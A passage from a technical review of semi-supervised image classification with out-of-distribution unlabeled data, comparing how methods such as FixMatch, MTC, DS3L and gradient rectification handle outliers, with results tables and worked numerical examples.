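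Easier outlier detection is again not enough to explain the ImageNet-30 result, although Saito and colleagues offer it as the reason. Detection was almost as easy on CIFAR-100 with 55 known classes and 100 labels per class, and FixMatch gained nothing there. The outlier share does not explain the result either, because π is about 0.38 if the ImageNet-30 classes are equal in size, close to the 0.4 of the CIFAR-10 task. The number of labels per class is also close to the 100 in the second row, where FixMatch gained only 0.7 points. ImageNet-30 has larger photographs, and Saito and colleagues used a different network for it, a ResNet-18. Either difference could matter, and the experiment does not separate them.

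No run used a clean pool, so we can't tell from this table how much of the 7.5-point loss in the first row came from outliers. This version of FixMatch may also have been unusually weak. Its error was 43.2% with 50 labels per class, whereas FixMatch in Li and colleagues' comparison of adaptive thresholds had an error of only about 7% on this kind of task with 25.

The known differences between the experiments include the training setup. To save computation, Saito and colleagues used two unlabeled images for each labeled one, where the original FixMatch used seven, and trained for fewer epochs. They also added an outlier detector to the model. Li and colleagues' use of the best epoch is unlikely to explain most of a 36-point gap. The first row is therefore evidence that FixMatch can do harm in one implementation, but much weaker evidence that it usually does harm when labels are this scarce.

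### Birds and fungi

Measuring both kinds of accuracy loss requires scores from training on labels alone, with a clean pool and with a contaminated pool. *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (Su, Cheng and Maji, 2021) reports all three for two datasets whose classes are species. The bird dataset has 5,959 labeled images of 200 species. Its pool has 26,640 unlabeled images of those species and 122,208 of 800 other bird species, so π is 0.82. The fungus dataset also has 200 labeled species, and its π is 0.83. Some species have many more images than others, as they would in a real collection.

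Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network from random weights, from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and from weights pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs covering 8,142 species. The table gives FixMatch's closed-set accuracy in percent. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Starting weights | Labels only | Clean pool | Contaminated pool | Loss from outliers | Contaminated pool minus labels only |
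|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Random | 20.6 | 28.1 | 19.2 | 8.9 | −1.4 |
| Birds | ImageNet | 52.7 | 57.4 | 49.7 | 7.7 | −3.0 |
| Birds | iNaturalist | 65.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
| Fungi | Random | 31.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 7.0 | −5.8 |
| Fungi | ImageNet | 53.8 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 5.1 | −2.6 |
| Fungi | iNaturalist | 52.4 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 5.6 | +0.7 |

FixMatch beat training on labeled data alone in all six rows when the unlabeled pool was clean. With outliers in the pool, it did worse than labeled data alone in five rows, and its lead in the sixth was no larger than the spread between runs. Su and colleagues found the same pattern on a second random split of the bird images.

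Other results in the same study show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of outliers. On CUB, a smaller bird dataset, the researchers used only five labels per species. From ImageNet weights, accuracy was 58.7% with labels alone, 53.2% for FixMatch with a clean pool and 52.8% with a contaminated one. Outliers account for only 0.4 points of the 5.9-point drop between the first and last figures. On the larger bird dataset, plain pseudo-labeling from random weights scored 16.7% with a clean pool and 12.2% with a contaminated one, against 20.6% for labels alone, so nearly half of its loss was not due to outliers. Su and colleagues suspect that the model was too inaccurate at the start and that pseudo-labeling amplified its mistakes.

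The FixMatch losses might be smaller with better settings. Su and colleagues used a threshold of 0.80, which admits more outliers than 0.95 would. They could also fit only 192 images in a batch, compared with 6,144 in the original ImageNet experiments, and accuracy fell sharply with even smaller batches. They chose the settings using scores on the bird test set and reused them for fungi, so the fungus results are the fairer test.

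Su and colleagues also tested a method that outliers harmed much less. They trained a teacher network on only the labeled images, then trained a student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities on every unlabeled image, with no threshold. Adding outliers lowered this method's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and it still beat training on the labeled images alone in all six rows. One likely reason is that the teacher never trains on the outliers, so its mistakes about them stay fixed, whereas FixMatch can reinforce its own mistakes by training on them. The soft probabilities may also help, since the student can learn to spread probability across several species for an unfamiliar bird instead of learning a single wrong label.

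### Outlier share

The purity formula predicts that losses grow with π. This is hard to test with a pool of fixed size, because more outliers mean fewer inliers. A pool of 50,000 images has 50,000 inliers at π = 0 but only 10,000 at π = 0.8, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Experiments with a fixed pool size can show how much worse a collection of a given size becomes in practice when more of it is off-topic, but they can't isolate the effect of the outliers themselves.

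In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead keep the inliers fixed. They use all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with four labels each and a pool of 50,000 inliers, and add images from other datasets to raise the outlier share to as much as 0.5. The table shows FixMatch's accuracy at a share of 0.5, averaged over five runs. The pass ratio is r_out/r_in from the purity formula, measured late in training.

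| Outliers added | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.34 ± 4.31 | | |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.53 ± 2.11 | −8.8 | 0.022 |
| STL-10 | 63.36 ± 5.85 | −8.0 | 0.020 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.51 ± 5.60 | −0.8 | 0.028 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67.84 ± 2.48 | −3.5 | 0.016 |
| Random noise | 69.04 ± 3.49 | −2.3 | 0.011 |

With the inliers held constant, raising π from 0 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by up to about 9 points. Less frequent training on inliers could explain part of this loss. Each training step uses 448 unlabeled images and the number of steps is fixed, so at π = 0.5 only about 224 images per step are inliers. The model therefore gets half as much practice on them, even though they are all still in the pool. This probably isn't the main cause of the loss with CIFAR-100, because house numbers dilute the batches just as much but lower accuracy by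 less than a point. The standard deviations are large, so small differences between the rows mean little.

With a pass ratio of 0.022 and π = 0.5, outliers make up only about 2% of the accepted pseudo-labels, which seems far too few to lower accuracy by 9 points. House numbers passed slightly more often than CIFAR-100 images but lowered accuracy much less. The outliers may have passed more easily early in training, when a wrong label does lasting damage, or they may hurt the network in a way that purity does not capture. Pass ratios recorded throughout training would help decide between these explanations.

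Saito and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are weak evidence of how the outlier share affects accuracy. The share, π, is about 0.5 in the task with 55 known classes and about 0.25 in the task with 80. FixMatch's gain over training on labels alone was smaller at the higher share, by 0.8 points with 50 labels per class and 0.6 points with 100. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the two tasks also have different numbers of known classes.

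### Similarity to the inliers

Outliers that resemble inliers seem to do more harm. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, CIFAR-100 photographs lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 8.8 points, while house numbers, digits and noise lowered it by 0.8 to 3.5. The inliers, number of labels and share of outliers were the same each time. The STL-10 result is harder to interpret because nine of that dataset's ten labeled classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so many of its unlabeled images probably show birds, cats or trucks and are not really outliers.

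Similarity matters less when the threshold is more permissive. FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for some classes, scored 79.19% with the clean pool. It lost 14.9 points with CIFAR-100 outliers and 9.8 with house numbers, far more than FixMatch lost with either. This is consistent with lower thresholds admitting more outliers. FlexMatch still finished slightly ahead of FixMatch with CIFAR-100 outliers, at 64.30% against 62.53%, because it started higher.

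Chen and colleagues argue that closed-set accuracy can hide damage from dissimilar outliers. Their evidence is an index of how unevenly the model spreads its predictions over the classes, which is 0 when every class gets an equal share. For FixMatch, it rose from 0.143 with the clean pool to 0.552 with house numbers, although accuracy hardly changed. But the index covers the whole unlabeled batch, including the outliers. Suppose a classifier divided the CIFAR-10 images evenly among ten classes and put every house number into one class. That class would get 55% of the predictions and each of the others 5%, so the index would be

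$$0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.1} + 9 \times 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.63$$

A high value can therefore occur even when the model handles inliers well. It is a useful warning that the pool contains something unusual, but it doesn't prove hidden damage to the classifier.

The bird and fungus results fit the pattern, since their outliers are close relatives of the labeled species. Su and colleagues point out that picking out the inliers in the 2018 experiment was relatively easy because animals and vehicles are so different. Their own datasets combine similar outliers with a very high outlier share, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

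### Number of labels

In Saito and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training FixMatch on the contaminated pool lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with 50 labels per class but raised it by 3.7 points with 400. More labels train a better classifier, which gives inliers more accurate pseudo-labels. The labels-only model's AUROC for separating outliers also rose from 63.9% with 50 labels per class to 76.8% with 400.

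On CIFAR-100, by contrast, FixMatch gained less when it had more labels. With 55 known classes, it gained 1.6 points with 50 labels per class and nothing with 100. With 80 known classes, the gain shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. More labels also raise the labels-only baseline, which leaves less room for any unlabeled pool to improve accuracy. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how good the initial classifier is. These figures show whether using the pool improved accuracy, but without clean-pool runs at each label count, they don't show whether outliers do more harm when labels are few.

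### Pretrained networks

In Su and colleagues' study, pretraining only moderately reduced the accuracy lost to outliers. For birds, FixMatch lost 8.9 points from random weights, 7.7 from ImageNet weights and 6.0 from iNaturalist weights. For fungi, the corresponding losses were 7.0, 5.1 and 5.6 points. The clean pool improved the pretrained networks' accuracy by only 2.5 to 6.3 points, so these losses were enough to erase nearly all of that gain or exceed it.

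The iNaturalist result for birds may be too favorable. That collection includes 1,248 bird species, some of which also appear in the test, although none of the photographs do. A network that has already learned many of the species from labels should be better at telling them apart than one that hasn't.

When Su and colleagues varied the threshold for plain pseudo-labeling on birds, a high value limited the harm from outliers more if the network started from iNaturalist weights than from ImageNet weights. At 0.95, the iNaturalist network's accuracy was 65.8% with the clean pool and 66.3% with the contaminated one, while outliers lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy from 54.4% to 52.8%. They suggest that the iNaturalist network's confidence is better calibrated, though its familiarity with birds could also explain the difference.

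The starting weights mattered far more than the pool. ImageNet pretraining raised the labels-only accuracy on birds from 20.6% to 52.7%, while FixMatch with a clean pool reached only 28.1% from random weights. Oliver and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. Their network, pretrained on shrunken ImageNet images and fine-tuned on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, had an error of 12.09%, against 13.13% for their best semi-supervised method. Removing 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes raised the error only to 12.91%. The same approach did not work convincingly for house numbers, so the pretraining data has to be reasonably close to the task.

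Su and colleagues' pretrained networks were both ResNet-50s trained on labeled photographs, so their results may not carry over to larger networks pretrained on much broader collections. Better features could reduce the accuracy loss by making outliers easier to separate. But they would also raise the labels-only baseline, so even a small loss could make the unlabeled pool not worth using. Settling this would require measuring the same three scores for a current pretrained network, with outliers that its pretraining data did not cover.

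## How can unseen classes be found without labels for them?

A labeled set of animals contains no trucks marked "not an animal", so any method for keeping trucks out of training has to identify them indirectly. Most methods give every unlabeled image a score and reject the images on one side of a cutoff. Others measure whether training on an image makes the classifier better or worse on labeled images, without trying to decide whether the image belongs to an unseen class.

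### Scores from the classifier's own predictions

The simplest score is the top softmax probability, which is often as high for outliers as for inliers. Uncertainty-aware self-distillation (UASD), which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes it steadier by averaging each image's predictions over past epochs. If p_k⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability of class k in epoch i, the score after t epochs is

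$$c = \max_k \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_k^{(i)}$$

Suppose the network gives an image of a truck horse probabilities of 0.96, 0.10 and 0.97 over three epochs. With τ = 0.95, FixMatch would train on it as a horse in two of them, but its average probability is only 0.68. A real horse with probabilities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98 averages 0.96. Averaging helps only when the predictions fluctuate. A truck that the network confidently classifies as a horse in every epoch still has a high average, and the feedback loop in pseudo-labeling tends to produce such consistent errors.

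Softmax also throws away the overall size of the raw scores. An energy score keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Low energy means strong evidence for at least one known class. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, with the first for horse, give an energy of −6.0, while −94, −99 and −100 give 94.0, although softmax assigns horse 0.99 in both cases. He, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, use a related score called energy discrepancy. They observe that a shortage of labels limits how well a model can identify unseen-class images. The follow-up paper, *SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of a suitable score function instead. Both explanations could be true. Energy separates a horse from an image with little evidence for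 any animal, but a truck that strongly activates the features for horses can also have low energy.

### Learning an outlier score

Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, train an outlier detector together with the classifier. Their method, MTC, adds an output s to the network, between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that an image is an outlier. It works as follows:

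1. Every labeled image gets a target of 0 and every unlabeled image a target of 1, even though many unlabeled images are inliers.
2. The network trains its new output to match these targets.
3. From the tenth epoch, the network's current output for each unlabeled image replaces that image's target at the end of every epoch.
4. After 100 epochs of training the detector alone, the classifier also starts to train, using the labeled images and the unlabeled images with low outlier scores.

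For an image with target t, the detector's loss is the cross-entropy

$$\ell = -t\ln s - (1-t)\ln(1-s)$$

An unlabeled horse has a target of 1, but it looks like the labeled horses, whose targets are 0, so the network might output 0.3. The loss is then −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and training pushes the output up. Once 0.3 becomes the new target, that push disappears, and training on the labeled horses can lower the output further. An unlabeled truck resembles none of the labeled images, so its output should stay close to 1.

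The third step copies the network's output to the target, which is better understood as removing the disagreement between them. Yu and colleagues describe it as minimizing the loss over the targets, but this isn't quite right. With the output s fixed at 0.8, for example, the loss is lowest at a target of 1, not 0.8.

The procedure depends on the network not memorizing the wrong targets first. Yu and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that a high learning rate makes such memorization less likely. If the network memorized which images were labeled, unlabeled horses would keep scores near 1 along with the trucks. This is presumably a greater risk when there are few labeled images to memorize.

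### Setting the cutoff

Filtering examples by score requires a cutoff. A fixed cutoff is the easiest to use, but the scores change as the network trains, so a value that separates seen-class from unseen-class examples in one epoch may not do so in another.

One can also fit the cutoff to labeled inliers, for example by choosing the value that accepts 95% of them. This controls the inlier pass rate, r_in, but not the outlier pass rate, r_out. At such a cutoff, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted most CIFAR-100 images. The labeled images should also be ones the network hasn't trained on, because it is unusually confident about its training images. With four labels per class, hardly any can be held out of training for this.

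MTC takes its cutoff from the unlabeled pool with Otsu's method, a technique from 1979 for separating the light and dark parts of an image. It tries every way of splitting the sorted scores into a low group and a high group, and picks the split with the greatest variance between the groups:

$$\sigma_B^2 = w_0\, w_1\, (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

Here w₀ and w₁ are the fractions of scores in the two groups, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the group means. For example, five outlier scores might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

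| Low group | High group | w₀w₁ | Difference in means | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.400 | 0.026 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.450 | 0.049 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.550 | 0.073 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.475 | 0.036 |

Otsu's method places the cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7, where most people would put it. It needs no labels or preset threshold, but it always splits the pool, even when the pool contains no outliers.

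The factor w₀w₁ is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the method can choose the wrong split when outliers are rare. Suppose five inliers have an outlier score of 0.1, four inliers have a score of 0.4, and a single outlier has a score of 0.8. Splitting off the outlier gives a between-group variance of 0.029, but splitting between 0.1 and 0.4 gives 0.036, so the method rejects four of the nine inliers. With the same inliers and nine outliers at 0.8, the correct split has the larger variance, 0.080 compared with 0.067.

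### How well MTC separates the groups

Yu and colleagues tested MTC on CIFAR-10, with all ten classes labeled and images from other datasets as outliers. They combined it with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on every unlabeled image without a confidence threshold. With 250 labels and 10,000 outliers from a scene photograph dataset, MTC kept 99.5% of the unlabeled inliers, and 99.4% of the images it kept were inliers. Its AUROC was 99.8%, compared with 54.3% for the top softmax probability. Adding MTC raised MixMatch's accuracy from 76.3% to 86.7%, close to the 87.7% that MixMatch reached without outliers in the unlabeled data.

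They also compared MTC with their own implementation of UASD. With outliers from TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, UASD kept only 66.5% of the inliers, though 96.8% of the images it kept were inliers. Based on the reported percentages, UASD accepted about 29,700 inliers and 970 outliers, while MTC accepted about 44,400 inliers and 690 outliers. The main difference was therefore that UASD discarded many more inliers. Accuracy was 82.4% for plain MixMatch, 83.5% with UASD and 86.4% with MTC.

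These outliers may have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers had shrunk the scene photographs and the TinyImageNet images to CIFAR-10's size, so a detector might recognize them partly by their image quality. But Yu and colleagues also ran a test using only CIFAR-10 images, with the animal classes as inliers and the vehicles as outliers. MTC still kept 98% of the inliers, and 94% of the images it kept were inliers, but it improved accuracy by only 2 points.

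In *OpenMatch*, Saito and colleagues argue that MTC can fail as the share of outliers varies. Yu and colleagues' own results support this when the share is low. The table shows percent accuracy with 250 labels and different numbers of scene photographs in the pool.

| Outliers added | π | MixMatch | MixMatch with MTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 88.16 | 84.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 82.98 | 86.20 |
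| 10,000 | 0.18 | 76.32 | 86.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.31 | 70.30 | 85.83 |

With 2,000 outliers, MTC lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wrong cutoff from Otsu's method, as in the example with one outlier. They suggest replacing the method with a setting for how many images to accept, but choosing that setting well requires a rough idea of π, which nobody knows for an unchecked pool. MTC's accuracy barely changed from π = 0.10 to 0.31, but the table doesn't cover shares as high as those in the bird and fungus pools.

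### Outliers that resemble inliers

Kong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown-Aware Graph Regularization for Robust Semi-supervised Learning from Uncurated Data*, argue that detectors based on similar features struggle when outliers look like inliers. They prefer to measure uncertainty in the logits, another name for the raw scores z, because the network computes these specifically to tell the labeled classes apart. Their score is a softmax probability with a temperature of T = 1.5:

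$$s(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, it gives 0.95 instead of 0.99. A high score here indicates an inlier.

Most of the improvement comes from training two classifiers on shared features, and the temperature is a small part of the method. One classifier trains with FixMatch on likely inliers. The other learns to spread its probabilities evenly on likely outliers and supplies the score. A single classifier would have to become more confident on some unlabeled images and less confident on others, and it would often misjudge which were which. For a model trained only on labeled images, with 100 labels per class, 26% of the confident inlier judgments on CIFAR-10 were wrong when the outliers were dissimilar to the inliers, and 49% were wrong when they were similar.

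The method fits two bell curves to the unlabeled scores in every epoch and uses their means as cutoffs for choosing likely inliers and outliers. If the means are 0.5 and 0.9, an image scoring 0.95 counts as an inlier, one scoring 0.4 counts as an outlier, and neither classifier uses an image scoring 0.7 as either. Running averages that start at 1 smooth the cutoffs. After one epoch with these means, the cutoffs would be 0.95 and 0.99, so the method begins by treating most of the pool as outliers.

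Kong and colleagues compared outliers from the same broad categories as the labeled classes with outliers from different categories. The table gives AUROC in percent with 100 labels per class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.7 | 64.7 | 74.1 | 68.7 |
| FixMatch | 58.5 | 59.4 | 66.7 | 62.6 |
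| MTC | 98.2 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.4 |
| Logit uncertainty, full method | 97.8 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 81.4 |

When the outliers resemble the inliers, MTC loses 20 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it is barely better than training on labels alone. The logit method is affected much less, but it still loses 10 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with dissimilar outliers, training the model to be uncertain about likely outliers raised FixMatch's AUROC from 66.7% to 82.2%, and using separate classifiers raised it to 89.1%. Another part of the method, which lets different kinds of outliers form separate clusters in the feature space, added another 2.7 points.

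### Disagreement between classifiers

Every score so far depends on what a single network has learned, largely from the labeled images. When labels are scarce, the network may be as unsure about horses as about trucks. In *Diversify and Conquer*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore look for differences that appear during training on unlabeled images. They trained several FixMatch models with the same labels and starting weights, but gave each a different set of 20,000 unlabeled images, half of them outliers. The models mostly agreed about inliers and often disagreed about outliers. The labeled horses push every model towards the same prediction for a horse, but a model's mistake about a truck depends on which other outliers it has seen.

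Training many networks is expensive, so their method attaches ten small classifiers, called heads, to one shared network. Each head trains with FixMatch, and an added penalty on the mutual information between heads makes their predictions less dependent on one another. The outlier score is the average agreement over pairs of heads:

$$\hat{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\big[\exp(-\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_1)\big]$$

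where p_i is the vector of probabilities from head i, and the L1 distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose three heads classify a truck as horse, deer or dog. Two of them give the probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the third gives 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. All three predictions pass a threshold of 0.95. The first pair has a distance of 0 and contributes 1, while each of the other pairs has a distance of 1.88 and contributes 0.15. The score is therefore 0.44, compared with 1 for a horse on which all three heads agree.

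The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, smooths them over time and uses Otsu's method to set a cutoff, τ_open. An image scoring above the cutoff has full weight in the FixMatch loss. Below it, the weight is (s/τ_open)^1.5, where s is the image's smoothed score. With a cutoff of 0.6, an image scoring 0.3 has a weight of 0.35, so an inlier that falls below the cutoff still contributes to the loss. Kong and colleagues found that rejecting too many images did more harm than rejecting too few.

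The table shows closed-set accuracy in percent after each part of the method was added. The CIFAR-100 task has 50 known classes with 10 labels each, and the ImageNet-30 task has 20 known classes with 1% of their images labeled.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.8 | 72.7 |
| Plus separate heads | 60.4 | 74.1 |
| Plus penalty on mutual information | 61.3 | 75.3 |
| Plus feature training based on the scores | 64.2 | 82.3 |
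| Plus soft weights | 65.4 | 84.4 |

Feature training produces the largest gain on both datasets. It uses the agreement scores to move likely outliers away from the known classes in the shared features. The penalty raises closed-set accuracy by only about a point, but it raises balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 41.5% to 54.9%, so it helps the heads identify outliers.

Kong and colleagues also tested their method on a more realistic collection of species photographs, with 9,721 labeled images of 810 species and 313,248 unlabeled images. Models trained from random weights reached 12.1% accuracy with labels alone, 13.9% with FixMatch and 17.7% with their method. They acknowledge two weaknesses. The penalty makes the heads differ on inliers as well as outliers, which can make training unstable when there are few classes, and on CIFAR-10 the method's balanced accuracy was lower than IOMatch's.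 Each extra head also takes memory in proportion to the number of classes, so they used six heads instead of ten on the species photographs.

### Weighting images by their effect on labeled data

An outlier matters for closed-set accuracy only if training on it harms the classifier. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, use this idea in a method called DS3L, which chooses a weight for each unlabeled image according to its effect on the labeled loss. This leads to two nested problems:

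$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{lab}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[L_{\text{lab}}(\theta) + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(\theta)\Big]$$

The inner problem, on the right, is to train the network's parameters θ on the labeled loss plus the weighted losses r_j of the unlabeled images. The outer problem is to adjust the weights w to lower the trained network's labeled loss. In DS3L, a small second network produces the weights.

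Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network from start to finish for every change in the weights. A cheap substitute takes one training step of size α and looks at the result. If θ′ is the network after that step and g_j is the gradient of r_j before it, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{lab}}(\theta')}{\partial w_j} = -\alpha\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{lab}}(\theta'),\, g_j\rangle$$

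An image's weight should rise if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the labeled gradient, and fall if it points the other way. For example, in a network with two parameters, the labeled gradient might be (2, 1), the gradient of an unlabeled horse (1, 1), and the gradient of a truck pseudo-labeled "horse" (−1, 1). The inner products with the labeled gradient are 3 and −1, so with α = 0.1 the derivatives are −0.3 and 0.1. If both images start with a weight of 0.5 and the weights take a step of size 1, the horse's weight rises to 0.8 and the truck's falls to 0.4, whether or not the truck looks unfamiliar.

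Guo, Zhang and colleagues claim that, in theory, DS3L is never worse than learning from the labeled data alone. This is plausible, at least for the labeled loss, because setting every weight to 0 gives the labels-only classifier, so the best weights can't produce a higher labeled loss. But this argument assumes both optimization problems are solved exactly, and a low loss on a few labeled images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new ones. In their experiments, existing methods were no better than supervised learning once 40% of the unlabeled data came from unseen classes, while DS3L still improved accuracy when that share was above 60%. The survey *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) points out that they compared DS3L with general semi-supervised methods and left out earlier ones designed for mismatched data.

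This approach works less well when labels are scarce, because it sets the weights using only the labeled loss. With six classes and four labels each, 24 labeled images determine the weights of thousands of unlabeled ones. The network may soon fit all 24 almost perfectly, and then the labeled gradient is close to zero and hardly affects the weights. Holding some labeled images out of training would give a more reliable loss for setting the weights, but would leave even fewer images to learn from.

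The single step causes a different problem. It registers only the immediate effect of an image, so it can miss harm that builds up over many steps, as in the feedback loop. Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, criticize DS3L for this kind of approximation and offer two alternatives. One takes J training steps before adjusting the weights, which makes training about 2 + J times as expensive. The other estimates how the fully trained network would respond to a change in the weights. That calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which they approximate by a series:

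$$H^{-1} \approx \sum_{p=0}^{P} (I-H)^p$$

If H were the single number 0.5, its inverse would be 2. With P = 0 the series gives 1, and with P = 3 it gives 1.875. Using P = 0 is nearly the same as looking one step ahead, and adding terms takes more of the later training into account. Zhao and colleagues also group similar unlabeled images into clusters and learn one weight per cluster, which leaves far fewer weights to learn from the labeled images.

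In his later dissertation, *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao (2022) reports that performance improved with more inner steps and more terms in the series. Adjusting the weights only every fifth step, and using only the network's last layer, kept the running time to 1.7 or 1.8 times that of ordinary semi-supervised training, compared with about 3 times for other robust methods. He also reports stable results with a validation set of only 25 images, so the method can work with a small labeled set.

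### Harm through batch normalization

Zhao and colleagues found that outliers can also do harm through batch normalization, which subtracts a feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose three horses have values of 1, 2 and 3 for some feature, for an average of 2. Adding two trucks with values of 9 and 10 raises the batch average to 5. The horse with a value of 3 was above average and is now below it, even though the trucks have no labels.

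In one experiment with artificial data, two classes of points formed interlocking crescents, and the outliers lay either close to the boundary between them or far away. Without batch normalization, distant outliers had little effect on the learned boundary, while nearby ones changed it substantially. With batch normalization, both kinds did damage. A common precaution is to leave the stored averages unchanged when the network processes unlabeled data. This helped, but the result was still worse than without batch normalization.

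To fix this, they also use the learned image weights when computing the averages. If each truck has a weight of 0.1, the average in the example is (6 + 1.9)/3.2, or about 2.5, which is close to the horses' average. Score-based filters have the same problem if they remove a truck from the loss but leave it in the batch, because the truck still disturbs the horses' features.

Rejected outliers may have lowered FixMatch's accuracy partly through batch normalization. That would help explain why accuracy fell so much in Chen, Fu and colleagues' experiment, even though few outliers passed the threshold late in training. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because images of house numbers should also disturb the batch averages, and they lowered accuracy only slightly.

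### Correcting the gradient

DS3L lowers the weight of an image whose gradient conflicts with the labeled one. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, keep the unlabeled images and remove only the conflicting part of their combined gradient. If g_s is the gradient of the labeled loss and g_u is the gradient of the unlabeled loss, the correction is

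$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s \quad\text{if } \langle g_u, g_s\rangle < 0$$

and otherwise g_u stays as it is. In the two-parameter example, the labeled gradient is (2, 1) and the truck's is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and the squared length of g_s is 5, so the correction adds one fifth of (2, 1) to the truck's gradient and gives (−0.6, 1.2). The inner product with (2, 1) is now 0. To a first approximation, a small step along the corrected gradient neither raises nor lowers the labeled loss.

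The new method never changes the labeled gradient. An older technique, PCGrad, adjusts both gradients when they conflict, which makes sense for two equally trustworthy tasks but not when one set of labels comes from people and the other from the network. The new method's guarantee covers only the labeled loss on the current batch, for a sufficiently small step, and only the parameters to which the correction applies. Chen, Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that the labeled gradient from a small batch can be too noisy to be reliable. They tried to average out some of this noise by comparing g_u with several recent labeled gradients instead of one.

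The method may help more with mistakes on difficult inliers than with outliers. When the researchers measured the angles between gradients, most outlier gradients were roughly perpendicular to the labeled one, and the strongest conflicts came from inliers with wrong pseudo-labels. The correction leaves perpendicular gradients unchanged, so many outliers can still harm the network, for example by using up its capacity or distorting its features.

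Chen, Shao and colleagues added the correction to three existing methods. The table gives closed-set accuracy for two of them, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The CIFAR tasks have 5 labels per class, and the ImageNet-30 task has labels for 1% of the images in the known classes.

| Known / unseen classes | IOMatch | IOMatch, corrected | Diversify and Conquer | Diversify and Conquer, corrected |
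|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 89.87 ± 1.26 | 91.87 ± 1.44 | 86.69 ± 3.74 | 87.63 ± 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 56.48 ± 1.86 | 56.75 ± 1.45 | 53.30 ± 1.45 | 53.45 ± 3.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 59.49 ± 0.99 | 60.61 ± 0.89 | 56.94 ± 0.77 | 57.19 ± 0.25 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 85.18 ± 1.80 | 85.90 ± 1.07 | 86.40 ± 0.08 | 87.40 ± 0.15 |

Most of these gains are smaller than the spread between runs. But the correction raised closed-set accuracy in all 27 CIFAR comparisons, by 0.6 points on average, which would be surprising if the correction had no effect. It slowed training by only about 11%, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

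A separate experiment compared the method with simpler ways of handling conflicts. With Diversify and Conquer on the 50-class CIFAR-100 task, accuracy was 56.8% without any correction, 55.8% with PCGrad, 55.1% when the researchers discarded every conflicting unlabeled gradient, and 58.6% with their method. Discarding the whole gradient probably loses useful information. The 1.8-point gain over no correction is hard to reconcile with the main table, where the same combination gained only 0.25 points on a task with the same classes and number of labels, so the evidence that the method helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

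## How does OpenMatch combine outlier detection with thresholding?

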